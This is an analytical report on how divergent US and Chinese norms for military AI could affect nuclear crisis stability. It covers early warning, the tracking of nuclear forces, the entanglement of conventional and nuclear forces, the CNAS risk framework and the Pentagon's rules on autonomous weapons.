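# Differing US and Chinese Norms on Military AI and the Risk of Nuclear Escalation in a Crisis

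## Crisis stability and what it means for military AI norms to diverge

The United States and China are both putting artificial intelligence (AI) into their armed forces, and each has nuclear weapons that can reach the other. Their governments follow different rules about what a machine may do without a person's approval. Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, an uncrewed Chinese vessel fires on an American destroyer and kills several crew members. Officials in Washington do not know whether a Chinese commander ordered the shot, whether the Chinese navy's rules let the vessel fire on its own, or whether the software mistook the destroyer for something else. Officials in Beijing may not know either, at least for the first few hours. Chinese leaders would face the same uncertainty if an uncrewed American vessel fired on a Chinese ship.

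The US response depends on which explanation officials believe. A shot that a commander ordered looks like the start of a war, while a malfunction may require only a phone call and an apology. With little time and few facts, officials will rely on what they think Chinese practice is, or assume that Chinese officers follow American rules, a habit known as mirror-imaging. *Averting AI Armageddon* treats such differences between US and Chinese practice as a danger to nuclear stability. Jacob Stokes, Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker wrote the report, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published in February 2025.

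### Crisis stability and its neighbours

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by using force first, or fears that the other is about to. The idea goes back to *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper the American economist Thomas Schelling wrote for the research institution RAND. Schelling considered two governments that each see a small chance of a surprise attack by the other. Each knows that the other is also afraid and so has a reason to strike early. Each therefore raises its estimate of the danger, which leads the other to raise its own. Schelling called this a "multiplier" and asked whether two rational players who understood their predicament could still fall victim to it. The fear is dangerous only when the side that strikes first fares better than the side that waits.

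Arms-race stability holds when neither side sees an advantage in building more weapons. It can conflict with crisis stability, as Schelling pointed out in *The strategy of conflict* (1980), first published in 1960. Disarmament calls for allowing fewer missiles, but guarding against surprise attack can require allowing more. Suppose each country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If a treaty caps both sides at 200, a country that fires all its missiles can expect to reduce its rival to the minimum of 100. At a cap of 400, the same all-out attack would leave 200, so a first strike would be less attractive even though both sides could have more weapons.

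Strategic stability is the broadest of these terms, and writers use it loosely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, defines it as a condition in which two or more countries see the balance between them, in both intentions and weapons, as steady enough that none needs to start or escalate a war. War remains possible under this definition, but only if a country chooses it because core interests are at stake. The uncrewed vessel tests crisis stability, which is one part of strategic stability.

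### How escalation starts

Escalation is deliberate when a leader means to raise the level of violence and expects the other side to notice. For example, a government losing a conventional war over Taiwan might order one small nuclear strike on a fleet or an airfield to force a halt. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, on the need for limited options that stand a chance of "favorably managing escalation". China's declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first rules out a Chinese strike of this kind, but its arsenal may come to include weapons small enough for one. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) cites a Pentagon judgement that China is probably pursuing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, less than that of the Hiroshima bomb.

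Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side takes a deliberate action without foreseeing its effect on the other. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. An American commander might bomb a DF-26 base only to protect an aircraft carrier, but a Chinese leader might see the strike as the start of a campaign against China's nuclear force. This risk arises from what specialists call entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share bases, sensors or networks, so that a conventional attack can threaten nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda (2026) observe in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that a country under attack from such a missile also cannot tell which warhead it carries. They include a recent case, in which India struck Pakistani air and missile bases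 in May 2025 that analysts believe have nuclear missions. Entanglement could have led to nuclear use in that conflict, but both governments took deliberate steps to keep the fighting conventional.

Accidental escalation results from an act that no authorised person ordered, such as an uncrewed vessel firing against its instructions because its software misread a radar return. If an admiral had instead delegated the decision, allowing the vessel to fire on any warship within five miles without fresh human approval, the same shot would count as inadvertent escalation, because the admiral acted on purpose but failed to foresee the result. A rival's navy would need to know the vessel's instructions to tell the two apart, and it will often have no way of learning them.

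### Warning, command and the ability to retaliate

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks and procedures that leaders use to receive warning, decide and transmit orders. The Modern War Institute at West Point cites an estimate that the US has more than 250 separate NC3 systems on the ground, in space, in the air and under the sea. Many countries already use AI in their NC3. All nuclear-armed states keep the details secret, so Kristensen and Korda can report only an assumption among analysts that AI mostly does support work, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators, and that it stays out of launch authority, targeting and advice to leaders in a crisis.

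Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. When a country is sure it has this capability, its leaders risk little by taking time to check an alarm, and its rival gains little by attacking. Submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers provide it best because they are hard to find. Missiles in silos are more vulnerable. One missile carrying several independently aimed warheads can destroy the missiles in as many as ten silos, so leaders who depend on silos may feel pressed to fire their missiles before they lose them.

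AI in non-nuclear systems could weaken second-strike capability. Drones might track mobile launchers, and networks of seabed sensors might detect submarines passing through narrow waters. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* emphasizes that a government that merely believes its rival can find its submarines may conclude that it must use its weapons early. How much AI would weaken second-strike capability is uncertain. The Modern War Institute article notes that AI can also help the side that is hiding its forces, for instance by steering swarms of underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine's signature.

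*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that the less confident a nuclear-armed state is in its second strike, the more likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways in its nuclear forces. If so, two countries with very unequal arsenals have a reason to arrive at different norms, whatever their diplomats say. The article concedes that the evidence to test this prediction does not yet exist, because the use of AI in nuclear forces is at too early a stage.

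Launch on warning means firing after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. This protects weapons that an attack might destroy but leaves leaders less time to think. The Pentagon believes that China is working towards such a posture under the name "early warning counterstrike". It says that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of its launch, that an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes, and that large ground radars can then probably confirm the launch. Requiring a second, independent kind of sensor guards against false alarms and resembles American and Russian practice.

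Every warning system produces some false alarms. *The Strategy of Conflict* gives the example of a system that can mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft or an attacking aircraft for a seagull. On a fixed budget, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system Oko falsely reported an American attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. If a Soviet leader had ordered a launch on that warning, the order would have been deliberate but caused by a machine's error. AI affects both the warning and the officer's response to it. Developers would have to train a warning algorithm largely on simulated attacks because they have no stock of real ones, and an officer who has learned to trust the algorithm may be slower than Petrov to doubt it.

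### The two arsenals in 2026

SIPRI's estimates for January 2026, which Kristensen and Korda compiled, show how unequal the two forces are.

| Nuclear warheads, January 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Military stockpile | 3,700 | 620 |
| Deployed on missiles or at operational bases | 1,770 | about 34 |
| In storage | 1,930 | 586 |
| Retired and awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | none |
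| Change in stockpile during 2025 | none | about 20 more |

The figure for China's deployed warheads is very uncertain. It is based partly on private remarks by American officials that Chinese submarines on patrol may carry nuclear-armed missiles.

The American nuclear stockpile is steady in size, but the government is replacing almost everything that carries it, including land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. China's stockpile is growing, and China already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. The Pentagon says that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields and expects it to have over 1,000 warheads by 2030. Kristensen and colleagues think this feasible but point out that the projection seems simply to extend the growth rate of 2019 to 2023, and the Pentagon has since reported slower production.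 El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* notes that SIPRI's estimate of about 20 new warheads in 2025 fits the slower pace. China would have to add about 76 a year to get from 620 to 1,000 by the end of 2030.

Analysts disagree about whether China's expansion would make it a nuclear equal. Perry World House describes a world with three nuclear "peers". Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the expansion will bring parity, and even 1,500 warheads, the Pentagon's highest projection, would be less than half of the present American stockpile. Crisis stability depends less on the total number of warheads than on how much of the smaller force would survive an attack. By Schelling's reasoning, a larger Chinese arsenal could make a crisis safer even while it makes the arms race worse. A Chinese move to launch on warning would make a crisis more dangerous, because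 it would leave less time to find out that an alarm was false.

No treaty limits the US or Chinese nuclear arsenal. New START, which held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor, and China was never a party to it. Its expiry also ended the official declarations on deployed American and Russian forces that outside analysts had used to check their estimates. When Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they announced no concrete arms-control agreement. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that the meeting produced a promise of dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but that China still maintains that Washington and Moscow must make substantial cuts first.

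### Where norms can diverge

A military AI norm is a shared expectation within a state about what its forces may let AI do. Divergence is the gap between two states' norms, which can be wider at one level than at another. The most visible level is declaration, which includes speeches, white papers and joint statements. The second level is rules and doctrine, which includes directives that bind officers and manuals on how to fight. The third is practice, or what units do with their systems in exercises and operations. Practice is the hardest for outsiders to observe and probably the most important in a crisis. Perry World House similarly argues that the military consequences of AI depend more on organisations, with their training and routines, than on the capabilities of any one model.

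Chinese nuclear policy shows how far declared policy and military practice can diverge within a single country. In June 2026 a defence ministry spokesman repeated that China will never be the first to use nuclear weapons and keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum that security requires (Mahmud, 2026, *China defends nuclear policy amid scrutiny of arsenal expansion*). Over at least the past five years, however, the Chinese rocket force has begun to practise high-alert duty and rapid launches meant to get its missiles off the ground before enemy missiles can hit them. This does not strictly contradict the declaration, since the enemy would have fired first. But a foreign planner who had read only the declaration would have a poor idea of how Chinese missile units now train.

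The United States and China can agree on a principle and still differ in how they apply it. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. An American president's order would go to crews whose missiles already carry warheads, while China stores most of its warheads apart from their launchers, so soldiers would first have to bring them out and fit them. People are in control in both cases, but the number of people involved and the time they have to catch a mistake are very different. The two presidents also may not have meant the same thing by human control. The Modern War Institute article cites Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who complains that phrases such as "human in the loop" often leave it unclear whether they cover the assessment of early-warning data that leaders would act on.

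The opposite is just as possible. Two governments might argue in public over a ban on autonomous weapons while their navies deploy similar vessels with similar permission to fire. Anyone comparing their official statements would then find a wide divergence that made no difference to how the vessels operated.

Two nuclear rivals with identical AI norms would still face false alarms, entangled forces and the fear of surprise attack. The question for the United States and China is whether the differences between their norms add to these existing risks and, if so, at which level the norms must differ to have that effect.

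## The CNAS analysis of AI and nuclear weapons

CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) offers a framework for judging the dangers AI could create between nuclear rivals, whether or not the rivals follow the same rules. It covers Russia as well as the United States and China. Stokes, Kahl, Kendall-Taylor and Lokker wrote it for readers who know foreign policy but may not know much about AI or nuclear weapons. Kahl was the Pentagon's under secretary for policy under Joe Biden.

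The CNAS analysis distinguishes several types of military AI: classification models (which might label objects in a satellite image), analytic and predictive models, generative AI, and autonomy. It then divides the subject by what the AI affects, which can be NC3, the structure of the nuclear balance, or conventional forces entangled with nuclear ones. According to the analysis, the risk of a particular use depends on the role of humans, how far the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attackers or defenders.

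### AI in nuclear command and control

AI is one more way of programming a computer, so it could be used almost anywhere a nuclear force already uses computers. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) starts from this point and arranges the possible uses by how much is at stake. Nobody objects to the lowest-stakes uses, such as a word processor completing a phrase in an officer's report, and nobody has seriously proposed the highest-stakes use, which is letting a computer decide to launch. The disputed uses in between include predicting which missile parts are about to fail, planning a cruise missile's flight path, combining data from the sensors that watch a region for an air attack, and suggesting courses of action to a commander during a war.

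Early warning is the clearest example of how using AI for something short of launch authority could lead to nuclear war. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational computer in the American command system, which produced a false alarm. Lin thinks that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have classified this as a real attack, because a realistic training tape contains the same sensor data that an attack would produce. Only someone who could look beyond the data would have realised that the alarm was false.

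If such a system had reported an attack to the president with high confidence, a human would still have made the decision to launch. But the president would have had no other information with which to check the report, and people tend to defer to computers even when they should not (automation bias). After interviewing 32 specialists, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) raises the same concern that human involvement may be necessary but insufficient when new technologies make the underlying information less reliable.

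AI could also make early warning safer. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) points out that a model can recognise patterns faster than a person and analyse more data, which could give leaders more time to decide and to de-escalate. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, lists four benefits: longer decision time, safer and more secure warheads, nuclear forces that are better able to survive an attack, and help in ending a crisis.

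Whether extra time on one side calms a crisis depends partly on how the other side sees it. The Bulgarian news site Actualno, in *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети* (2026), relays a New York Times review of more than 100 studies by Chinese military and civilian researchers. Some researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences argue that AI would let the United States decide faster in a crisis, leaving its rivals less time to respond. Others share the Western concern that commanders may trust automated assessments too much.

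A few writers would go further and automate retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out their reasoning. Hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave less time to respond, so a first strike might destroy a country's command system before its leaders can give an order. An automated system, such as the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, would make retaliation more certain and therefore deter the attack. Few scholars support this argument, because a malfunction could start the war the system is meant to prevent. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, found the same objection in China. Its *Experts indicate evolving safeguards for early warning counterstrike posture* cites a 2021 article in the PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, whose author used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation.

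AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand the launch decision to AI, partly because real training data is scarce and an enemy could deceive the system. If this is right, the most important uses of AI are those that shape what leaders believe before they decide.

Both countries seem to be adopting AI for nuclear uses slowly or quietly. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, in War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), write that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although the department is adding AI to NC3 cybersecurity. According to SIPRI (2026), China has integrated decision-making and situational-awareness functions into radars, early-warning platforms and the H-6N bomber. This puts Chinese AI close to the warning process but does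 not show how much Chinese officers rely on it.

### Finding missiles and submarines

The structure of the nuclear balance includes how many weapons each side has and how many would survive an attack. CNAS's *The AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the report, gives this category the wider name "broader challenges to strategic stability". The example specialists discuss most is the use of AI to find a country's hidden weapons.

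Satellites and underwater sensors can collect far more data than analysts can study. An AI system might pick out the faint or brief signals that reveal a launcher or submarine and then predict where it will go next. If it could do this for most of a rival's weapons, a disarming first strike would begin to look possible. Lin warns that an adversary with this ability might be more likely to attempt one.

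The country whose weapons are at risk may react long before anyone attacks. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025), a government that fears falling behind could diversify its nuclear forces, automate them further, or adopt launch on warning. In studies that Actualno describes, some Chinese researchers already express this fear, warning that faster detection and targeting could expose more of China's arsenal and make a first strike seem more feasible to American leaders. The concern could also make Beijing less willing to accept limits on its smaller force.

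An actual disarming strike would be extremely difficult. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an AI system has a 95 per cent chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, the system will miss five launchers on average, and the probability that it finds all 100 is about 0.6 per cent. Even with a 99 per cent chance of finding each launcher, the probability of finding all 100 is only about 37 per cent. The attacker would also have to destroy each launcher before it moved. The errors may not be independent, since a decoy that fools the system once may fool it many times.

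A president would also have to trust the system. Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, asks her listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI knows "with 100% certainty" where all of China's nuclear weapons are. Nobody could test the claim fully without starting a war, and one mistake could lead to the destruction of an American city. These doubts make a deliberate first strike less likely, but they may not reassure Chinese planners, who cannot be sure how well the American system works or how much an American president would believe it. CNA similarly notes that leaders base their choices on the military balance, which AI makes harder to assess.

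AI could help protect nuclear forces as well as track them. CNA includes the survivability of nuclear forces among the areas where AI could reduce risk, and Chinese military institutes are studying whether AI can protect China's own force. The overall effect on crisis stability therefore depends on whether methods of hiding nuclear forces improve as fast as methods of finding them, and on whether each government believes they do.

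### Entanglement of conventional and nuclear forces

AI can create nuclear danger without being part of a nuclear force. Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist, described the underlying problem in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), before AI was central to the discussion. She considered a long conventional war over Taiwan in which American forces attacked Chinese submarines, missile units, air defences and command networks, some of which would also support China's nuclear forces. A campaign meant only to win the conventional war could therefore weaken China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

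Chinese leaders would have to guess at American intentions with poor information during a war. Talmadge argued that they could reasonably fear that the United States was trying or preparing to destroy their nuclear force. They might then see a limited nuclear strike as the least bad choice, despite their promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

*Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), by the physicist and nuclear policy analyst James Acton, examines the satellites, radars and communications systems that serve both nuclear and conventional operations, often far from the fighting. American early-warning satellites can detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, so China or Russia might attack them to help its conventional missiles get past defenses. US officials could mistake the attack for preparation for a nuclear strike, which Acton calls "misinterpreted warning".

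Acton also identified a "damage-limitation window". A government that expects a nuclear war may plan to reduce the harm by destroying enemy missiles before launch or shooting them down in flight, and it needs working sensors to do either. If conventional attacks are steadily destroying those sensors, the government may feel that it must act while it still can. A third and older pressure is crisis instability, in which leaders fear losing the ability to retaliate.

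Lin gives an example in which AI sets off this process. An AI system has permission to attack satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons, but the same satellites also support the enemy's nuclear forces. Even if the system works as its designers intended, the enemy may see a strategic attack. A human officer could make the same mistake, but delegating the decision to AI removes one chance for an officer to ask what else the satellites do, and it may allow many attacks before anyone notices the enemy's reaction. AI that only selects targets could also speed up a campaign of the kind Talmadge described, so that Chinese leaders would see their forces weaken over days instead of weeks.

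Chinese writers see a similar danger in swarms of conventional drones. The 2021 PLA Daily article, also discussed in the Jamestown Foundation's work on AI and Chinese nuclear forces, warned that swarms could get through layered air defences and strike China's means of retaliation. Possible targets include missile launchers, early-warning systems and NC3. The article called the result "unilaterally assured destruction", a play on mutually assured destruction. Some Chinese experts doubt that AI will make conventional forces this effective. Chinese leaders may hear both views, and the danger grows if they believe American drones are this capable.

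CNAS also sees a use for AI in reducing the danger. It recommends that the United States invest in AI-enabled cyber and space capabilities that improve defence and resilience, reduce the incentive to attack in those areas and lessen the risks of entanglement. If software could quickly detect an intrusion or reroute messages when a satellite fails, an attacker would gain less from disabling one satellite, and the victim could wait to respond until it knew what had happened. The benefit would be smaller if the rival feared that the same cyber tools could attack its command system.

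### Judging one use against another

CNAS's three risk factors are meant to explain why some uses of AI are more dangerous than others. The role of humans covers what people still decide and whether they have the time and information to decide well. A single point of failure is a component whose breakdown can bring down the whole system because it has no backup. The offence-defence balance concerns whether AI helps an attacking country more than a defending one.

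Predictive maintenance is one of the safest candidates for AI use. A model could study sensor readings from a fleet of missiles and predict which valves will soon fail. A technician usually has days to open a missile and inspect the valve. A wrong prediction wastes a spare part or leaves one missile unreliable. The model becomes a single point of failure only if the force gives up its ordinary inspections, because one blind spot could then hide the same defect across the whole fleet.

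It is less clear whether maintenance favours offence or defence, because more reliable missiles strengthen both retaliation and a first strike. CNA lists nuclear force maintenance among the uses of AI that could either raise or lower nuclear risk, depending on who uses it and for what purpose. Even so, this case has most of the features Lin associates with lower risk: a mistake has limited consequences, people have time to review the output, and they can judge the model by checking whether the valve was failing.

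Automated missile warning does much worse on the role of humans. An officer may have only minutes to accept or reject the system's conclusion. People largely cannot understand the internal workings of an advanced machine-learning model, so the officer cannot retrace how it reached its answer. The officer also cannot safely wait to see whether the answer was right.

The greatest difference between the two cases may be the risk of a single point of failure, because a shared AI model can undo the protection that independent sensors provide. To use hypothetical numbers, suppose a military checks satellite and radar warnings against each other, and each system gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both will be wrong together on about one day in a million. If one AI model interprets the data from both and has a flaw that makes it report a false attack on one day in 10,000,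 the two systems will appear to confirm a false attack at least 100 times as often, even though the military still has two sensors.

Good warning generally helps the defender, who can move forces out of danger before an attack arrives. An attacker can use AI too, perhaps to feed false data into the warning system or to disable it. The effect of better warning also depends heavily on how a government uses it. The government might take the extra minutes to check an alarm, or it might become confident enough to adopt launch on warning, and then any remaining error could start a war.

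The factors help to separate these two cases, but most decisions will be harder. CNAS's summary does not weight the factors, so they cannot settle what to do about a system that keeps a person in charge but also creates a single point of failure. Governments may have no better method. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) reports that specialists at a meeting on AI in NC3 knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to expand its use. CNAS recommends that policymakers develop policy and technical criteria for when and how to keep humans involved. FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes in more detail that the Pentagon and the agency responsible for American warheads write a standard assessment method and apply stricter oversight wherever a failure could affect escalation or deterrence.

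Other work supports much of the framework but questions whether its three factors are complete. CNA reached a similar view two years before CNAS, concluding that AI in nuclear operations is not inherently risky and that the danger depends on the AI's function, technical characteristics and relationship to human operators. Lin adds a country's nuclear posture, since the same warning software is riskier in a country that relies on missiles in silos than in one without them. CNAS examines each country's nuclear modernisation but does not include posture among its three factors, and Lin makes a good case that it should.

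The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that small errors in several systems can compound, which is a problem for any method that assesses uses one at a time. For instance, a maintenance model might wrongly clear a faulty radar, and a warning model might then treat the radar's bad data as sound, though each model could look acceptable alone. The paper argues that no current simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are essential but insufficient. It therefore favours caution even where a particular use seems to add little risk.

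### Norms in the CNAS report

The CNAS analysis ends with eight recommendations for the United States. Four are steps it could take alone: learning more about AI and nuclear weapons, setting criteria for human involvement, including AI in reviews of the American arsenal, and investing in more resilient cyber and space systems. The fifth is to consult closely with allies about how AI will affect American promises to defend them. The other three depend more on other governments: bringing AI into diplomacy on strategic risks, promoting norms for the safe use of AI around nuclear weapons, and pursuing risk-reduction and crisis-management arrangements with China and Russia.

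Experts disagree about how much the diplomatic proposals can achieve. Perry World House sees more potential for cooperation at the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons than in other areas of either subject. Lin expects little from agreements that limit military AI, because inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code running on it. He has more hope for limits that countries set for themselves. His objection about inspection applies most strongly to a binding ban. CNAS calls for norms and crisis-management arrangements, which are less demanding, and some of its proposals, such as better communication in a crisis, would not require anyone to inspect code.

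The CNAS analysis treats American and Chinese attitudes to norms as part of the diplomatic setting. StratNews Global's *Study Flags Perils Of Mixing AI With Nuclear Weapons*, a news account of the CNAS report, contrasts American support for international norms on responsible military AI with Chinese and Russian reluctance to accept binding agreements. The account is unreliable on details, since its list of recommendations differs from the one CNAS published, but SIPRI's 2026 study supports the general contrast. The United States promoted a political declaration on responsible military AI in 2023, and China did not join. SIPRI also cautions that American norms may be changing, because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 puts competitiveness ahead of regulation.

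CNAS's summary presents shared norms as a remedy but does not list differences between American and Chinese norms among its three risk factors. The argument that these differences themselves make a crisis more dangerous therefore goes beyond the summary's framework. Evidence that AI can cause false alarms or threaten submarines does not establish that argument.

In the earlier example, an uncrewed Chinese vessel fires on an American destroyer. If Chinese rules let the vessel fire without approval, it would be a risk under CNAS's factor on the role of humans, and the same risk would exist if the American navy adopted the Chinese rule. The divergence argument adds the risk of mirror-imaging. If American officers must approve every shot by their own vessels, they may assume that a Chinese commander approved this one. Assessing either country's vessels alone would not reveal this risk.

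The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published in September 2026. Sisson is concerned that a country under attack by an autonomous system might be unable to tell whether the attack was ordered or accidental. Jiang wants the US and Chinese governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, because each could otherwise use the term to justify a different level of machine autonomy.

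## American rules and doctrine on military AI

American officers need not approve every shot, although the earlier comparison of Chinese and American vessels assumed that they must. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, allows weapons that select and attack targets without an operator. Much of its text covers which officials must approve such a weapon before the armed forces build or use it. Since January 2026 the Trump administration has pressed the Pentagon to adopt AI much faster, and in June it ordered a revision of the directive. Nuclear weapons fall under a stricter promise that people will stay involved, but less of it is in law than its firm wording suggests.

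### What Directive 3000.09 allows

The Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The rewritten version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and could override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, such as a particular flotilla rather than every ship of a certain class.

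Both kinds of weapon must be designed to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when to use force. The directive never defines "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment changes with the setting. A commander can also exercise that judgment well in advance, for example by sending an armed boat into a stretch of sea for two hours, set to attack any warship it finds there, even though nobody approves each attack. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out before the 2023 revision that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop" (CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion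 Remains Widespread*), and the revision did not change this.

A new autonomous weapon normally has to pass two reviews by senior officials. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before the forces field it, they must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the research official. The reviewers check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop or ask an operator for instructions. They also check the legal review, the plans for testing, and the risk to people and objects that are not targets. By the second review, testers must have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly. If its algorithms or intended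 targets change substantially, the weapon must go through the reviews again.

Many systems with some autonomy do not need these reviews.

| System | Example | Senior review under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | A missile that homes in on a ship an officer has selected | No |
| Supervised defence of a crewed ship or a base against sudden or massed attack | A gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles | No |
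| Supervised defence of a deployed uncrewed vehicle or vessel | A drone boat that shoots down an approaching drone | No |
| Non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment | A jammer that picks which radars to disrupt | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | A drone boat that searches for warships and attacks them | Yes, twice |
| Cyber operations | Software that breaks into a rival's network | Directive does not apply |

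The exemption for supervised defence of uncrewed vessels matters most for the kind of incident that could begin a crisis over Taiwan. An American drone boat could fire on a Chinese drone without a human approving that particular attack and without any senior official having reviewed the boat's design. Its supervisor could try to stop the attack, but might have only seconds to do so. The exemption for cyber operations is wider. The directive would not cover an American AI tool that disabled a Chinese satellite link through a network intrusion, even if the link also carried nuclear orders, though other policies and laws would still apply.

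The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review for "urgent military need". A waiver would not lift the separate requirement to allow for human judgment, but officials would be most likely to ask for one during a war scare.

Even a weapon that follows the rules can be hard to classify. Just Security describes a brigade launching a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. Policy can also make a weapon less autonomous than its hardware allows. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission under human supervision, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each strike.

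Campaigners and defence specialists interpreted the 2023 revision similarly but disagreed about whether it was adequate. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks. The experts in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) thought it made an obscure review process clearer without forbidding development or deployment.

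The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Donald Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue an updated directive and ordered annual reviews of it. The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. It may have done so without announcing it. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 without an announcement. The 2023 directive remains the best guide to the American rules, but a newer one may already have replaced it.

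### The ethical principles and the Political Declaration

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for its use of AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Traceable" means that the people concerned understand how a system works and can audit it, and "governable" means that they can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. The 2023 directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with all five principles, which gives them the directive's authority over weapons as long as that wording remains.

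The principles have weaker standing elsewhere. A 2021 memo developed them into six tenets, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about how closely they followed the tenets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most of the projects had taken at least initial steps. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. The office that teaches the tenets had filled three of its 10 authorised posts. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the tenets are "a memo" and not a department instruction. Ten projects are too few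 to describe the whole Pentagon, and some were at an early stage, but the survey offers rare evidence of how the tenets are applied in practice.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy took similar ideas abroad. The State Department launched it in 2023, and more than 50 governments have endorsed it, though China has not. Endorsing governments promise that senior officials will oversee the most consequential uses of AI and that their forces will be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not legally binding. The Trump administration's two main texts on military AI in 2026 neither mention it nor withdraw the United States from it, so the earlier administration's commitment still stands, though the present administration seldom invokes it.

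### The 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The strategy orders the department to become an "AI-first" force and names seven projects to set the pace, each with a single leader and a first demonstration due within six months. One of them, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI. The strategy does not say whether the resulting swarms may fire without approval.

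Another project, Agent Network, may matter more in a crisis. It develops AI agents, programs that carry out several steps on their own, to help commanders with work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. In June the Pentagon announced that it would field a network of this kind, and its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that are not weapons. A network that finds and ranks targets might therefore not need the senior review if an officer gives the final order, even when the officer has little time to question the list. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such agents fall under the directive's definitions.

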